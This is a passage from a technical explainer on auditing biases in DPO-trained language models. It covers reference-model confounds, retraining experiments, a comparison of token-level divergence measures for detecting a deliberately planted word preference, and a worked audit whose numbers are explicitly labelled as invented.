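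The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin, so the reference margin appears on both sides of the equation. Any part of it that the policy doesn't share pushes b towards −1. This is expected when the reference comes from another model family, so b is easiest to interpret when the policy started from the reference. Log-probability also falls with length, which makes b and c hard to separate unless the data include pairs of equal length.

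The quality ratings can also be biased. The judge that Ferrara and colleagues used on the 8B models ranked the training methods almost exactly by answer length. With such a judge, the regression would attribute part of the length effect to quality. The regression follows from the formulas too, and it shows an association, not a cause.

### Rebuilding one part and retraining

Developers have to retrain to find the cause of a bias. They could keep the preference pairs and rebuild the reference by fine-tuning it on examples, half of which have the attribute. Or they could keep the reference and rebuild the rejected responses so that the attribute is equally common in the rejected and preferred responses.

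According to the formulas, rebuilding the reference should change the policy's odds of producing the attribute by the same factor as the reference's odds, but leave the tilt toward the attribute unchanged. Rebuilding the rejected responses should change the tilt, because the learned reward depends on how common the attribute is in the chosen and rejected responses.

Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with balanced signatures is a published example of the first design. Their reference model used both groups of names about equally often, so the shift to 96% must have come from the preference stage.

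Another of their experiments shows that a biased reference can affect a policy even when the labels are neutral. They used the policy that favoured woman-coded names 96% of the time as both the starting model and the reference. For training pairs, they took its own answers, changed only the signatures and included every pair in both orders. These labels contain no preference between names, so the ordinary DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference's 96% rate. They had to add a fixed offset to the loss to lower the rate. The offset derived from theory lowered it only to 74%, while a larger, calibrated offset lowered it to about 50%.

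Balancing one attribute can shift the bias to another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirected optimisation pressure. Ferrara and colleagues saw this with R-DPO, which penalises length. At the penalty's published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the length-adjusted share containing Markdown was 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. A retraining test should therefore use more than one random seed and measure several attributes, including some that nobody tried to change.

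### Planting a known trait

We can check whether a test works by giving a model a known bias and seeing whether the test finds that bias and nothing else. Christian and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer value questions with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The altered model used one of these words on every held-out prompt. They then compared it with the original model and checked whether the ten words ranked highest among all tokens in the vocabulary.

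The plain log-ratio is a poor choice for this search because it ignores how large the probabilities are. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ gets a log-ratio of 13.8, although neither model will realistically ever write it. A token that rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 gets only 11.5. Training also barely constrains the exact probability of a token that almost never occurs, so differences between models on such tokens are largely accidental.

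The team compared eight measures. In the table, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a token's probabilities under the original and altered models, and $m$ is their average. The two score columns use the invented probabilities from the previous paragraph. The last column gives the actual result when the prompt format matched the training format.

| Measure | Formula | Boosted word | Stray token | Found all ten words |
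|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | $\log p_2 - \log p_1$ | 11.5 | 13.8 | No |
| Floor at −20 | $\max(\log p_2, -20) - \max(\log p_1, -20)$ | 11.5 | 1.6 | No |
| Floor at −10 | $\max(\log p_2, -10) - \max(\log p_1, -10)$ | 7.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Weighted by original model | $p_1(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹³ | No |
| Weighted by altered model | $p_2(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | 1.15 | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
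| Mixture-weighted | $\frac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | 0.58 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Weighted by geometric mean | $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}\,(\log p_2 - \log p_1)$ | 0.004 | 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}\big(p_2 \log \frac{p_2}{m} - p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{m}\big)$ | 0.035 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |

Weighting by the original model gives the boosted word almost no weight, because the original model rarely produced it. The geometric mean also gives the word too little weight, but the effect is milder.

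Christian and colleagues chose the mixture-weighted log-ratio and call it the most sensitive of the eight measures, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. With the matching format, four measures found all ten words, and without it the mixture-weighted measure tied with weighting by the altered model. The researchers preferred the mixture because swapping the two models only reverses the sign of each score.

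The mixture-weighted measure also passed the second half of the test. Of the ten word lists in the dictionary of moral terms, only the altered authority list had a non-zero score. The researchers report this check only for that measure, so it doesn't show that the other measures would have failed. The check is also fairly easy to pass, because the weighting pushes a word's score towards zero if neither model writes it.

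The planted trait was extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how small a bias the measure can detect. Developers could repeat it with traits that appear in 20%, 5% or 1% of answers. The weighting also works only for single tokens or very short answers, because a long response has such a low probability that its weighted score would be close to zero. After weighting, the difference between two scores also no longer estimates the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other. The measure is useful for finding differences between models, but not as a replacement for the implicit reward.

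### A worked audit with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. A developer suspects that an implicit reward penalises answers that open with a disclaimer. The policy was trained with DPO at β = 0.5, with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. Another model, which rarely uses disclaimers, wrote the preferred responses, and the SFT model wrote the rejected ones.

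The developer prepares 800 answers in two versions, with and without a disclaimer. New raters choose each version half the time. The policy's average log-odds in favour of the disclaimer are 0.2.

| Scored against | Reference's log-odds | Tilt | Share of raters this implies would prefer the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1.2 | −0.50 | 38% |
| Base model | −1.8 | +1.00 | 73% |

Changing the reference from the SFT model to the base model reverses the verdict on 416 pairs, or 52%. Switching between two copies of the SFT model trained with different random seeds reverses only 24, so the choice of reference clearly matters. The raters split evenly, but the verdicts lean to one side under both the SFT and base references.

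To check the method, the developer trains a copy of the policy to end its answers with a friendly closing line. The tilt toward closing lines rises by 1.6 and the tilt toward disclaimers changes by 0.01, so the test can detect a planted habit without registering it as a tilt toward disclaimers.

Length doesn't explain the penalty. In a regression on ordinary pairs, each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward. A 25-token disclaimer should therefore raise the reward slightly, by 0.05, whereas the penalty lowers it.

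The developer then retrains twice, each time starting from the original SFT model and changing one thing, and measures each tilt against the reference from that run.

| Training run | Reference's log-odds | Policy's log-odds | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Reference rebuilt with disclaimers in half its examples | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Rejected responses rebuilt with as few disclaimers as the preferred ones | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.05 |

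Rebuilding the reference barely changes the tilt, but rebuilding the rejected responses almost removes it. The penalty on disclaimers therefore came from the rejected responses, which contained more disclaimers than the preferred ones. The reference still had a large effect on the policy. Given an answer with and without a disclaimer, the original policy would pick the version with it 55% of the time, compared with 29% for the policy with the rebuilt reference.

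The +1.00 tilt measured against the base model mostly reflects the disclaimers the model learned during SFT, not what raters prefer. A developer who wants a reward that is neutral about disclaimers can use the third run, but its policy would still pick the disclaimer 75% of the time. To make the policy neutral too, the developer would have to change the SFT data.
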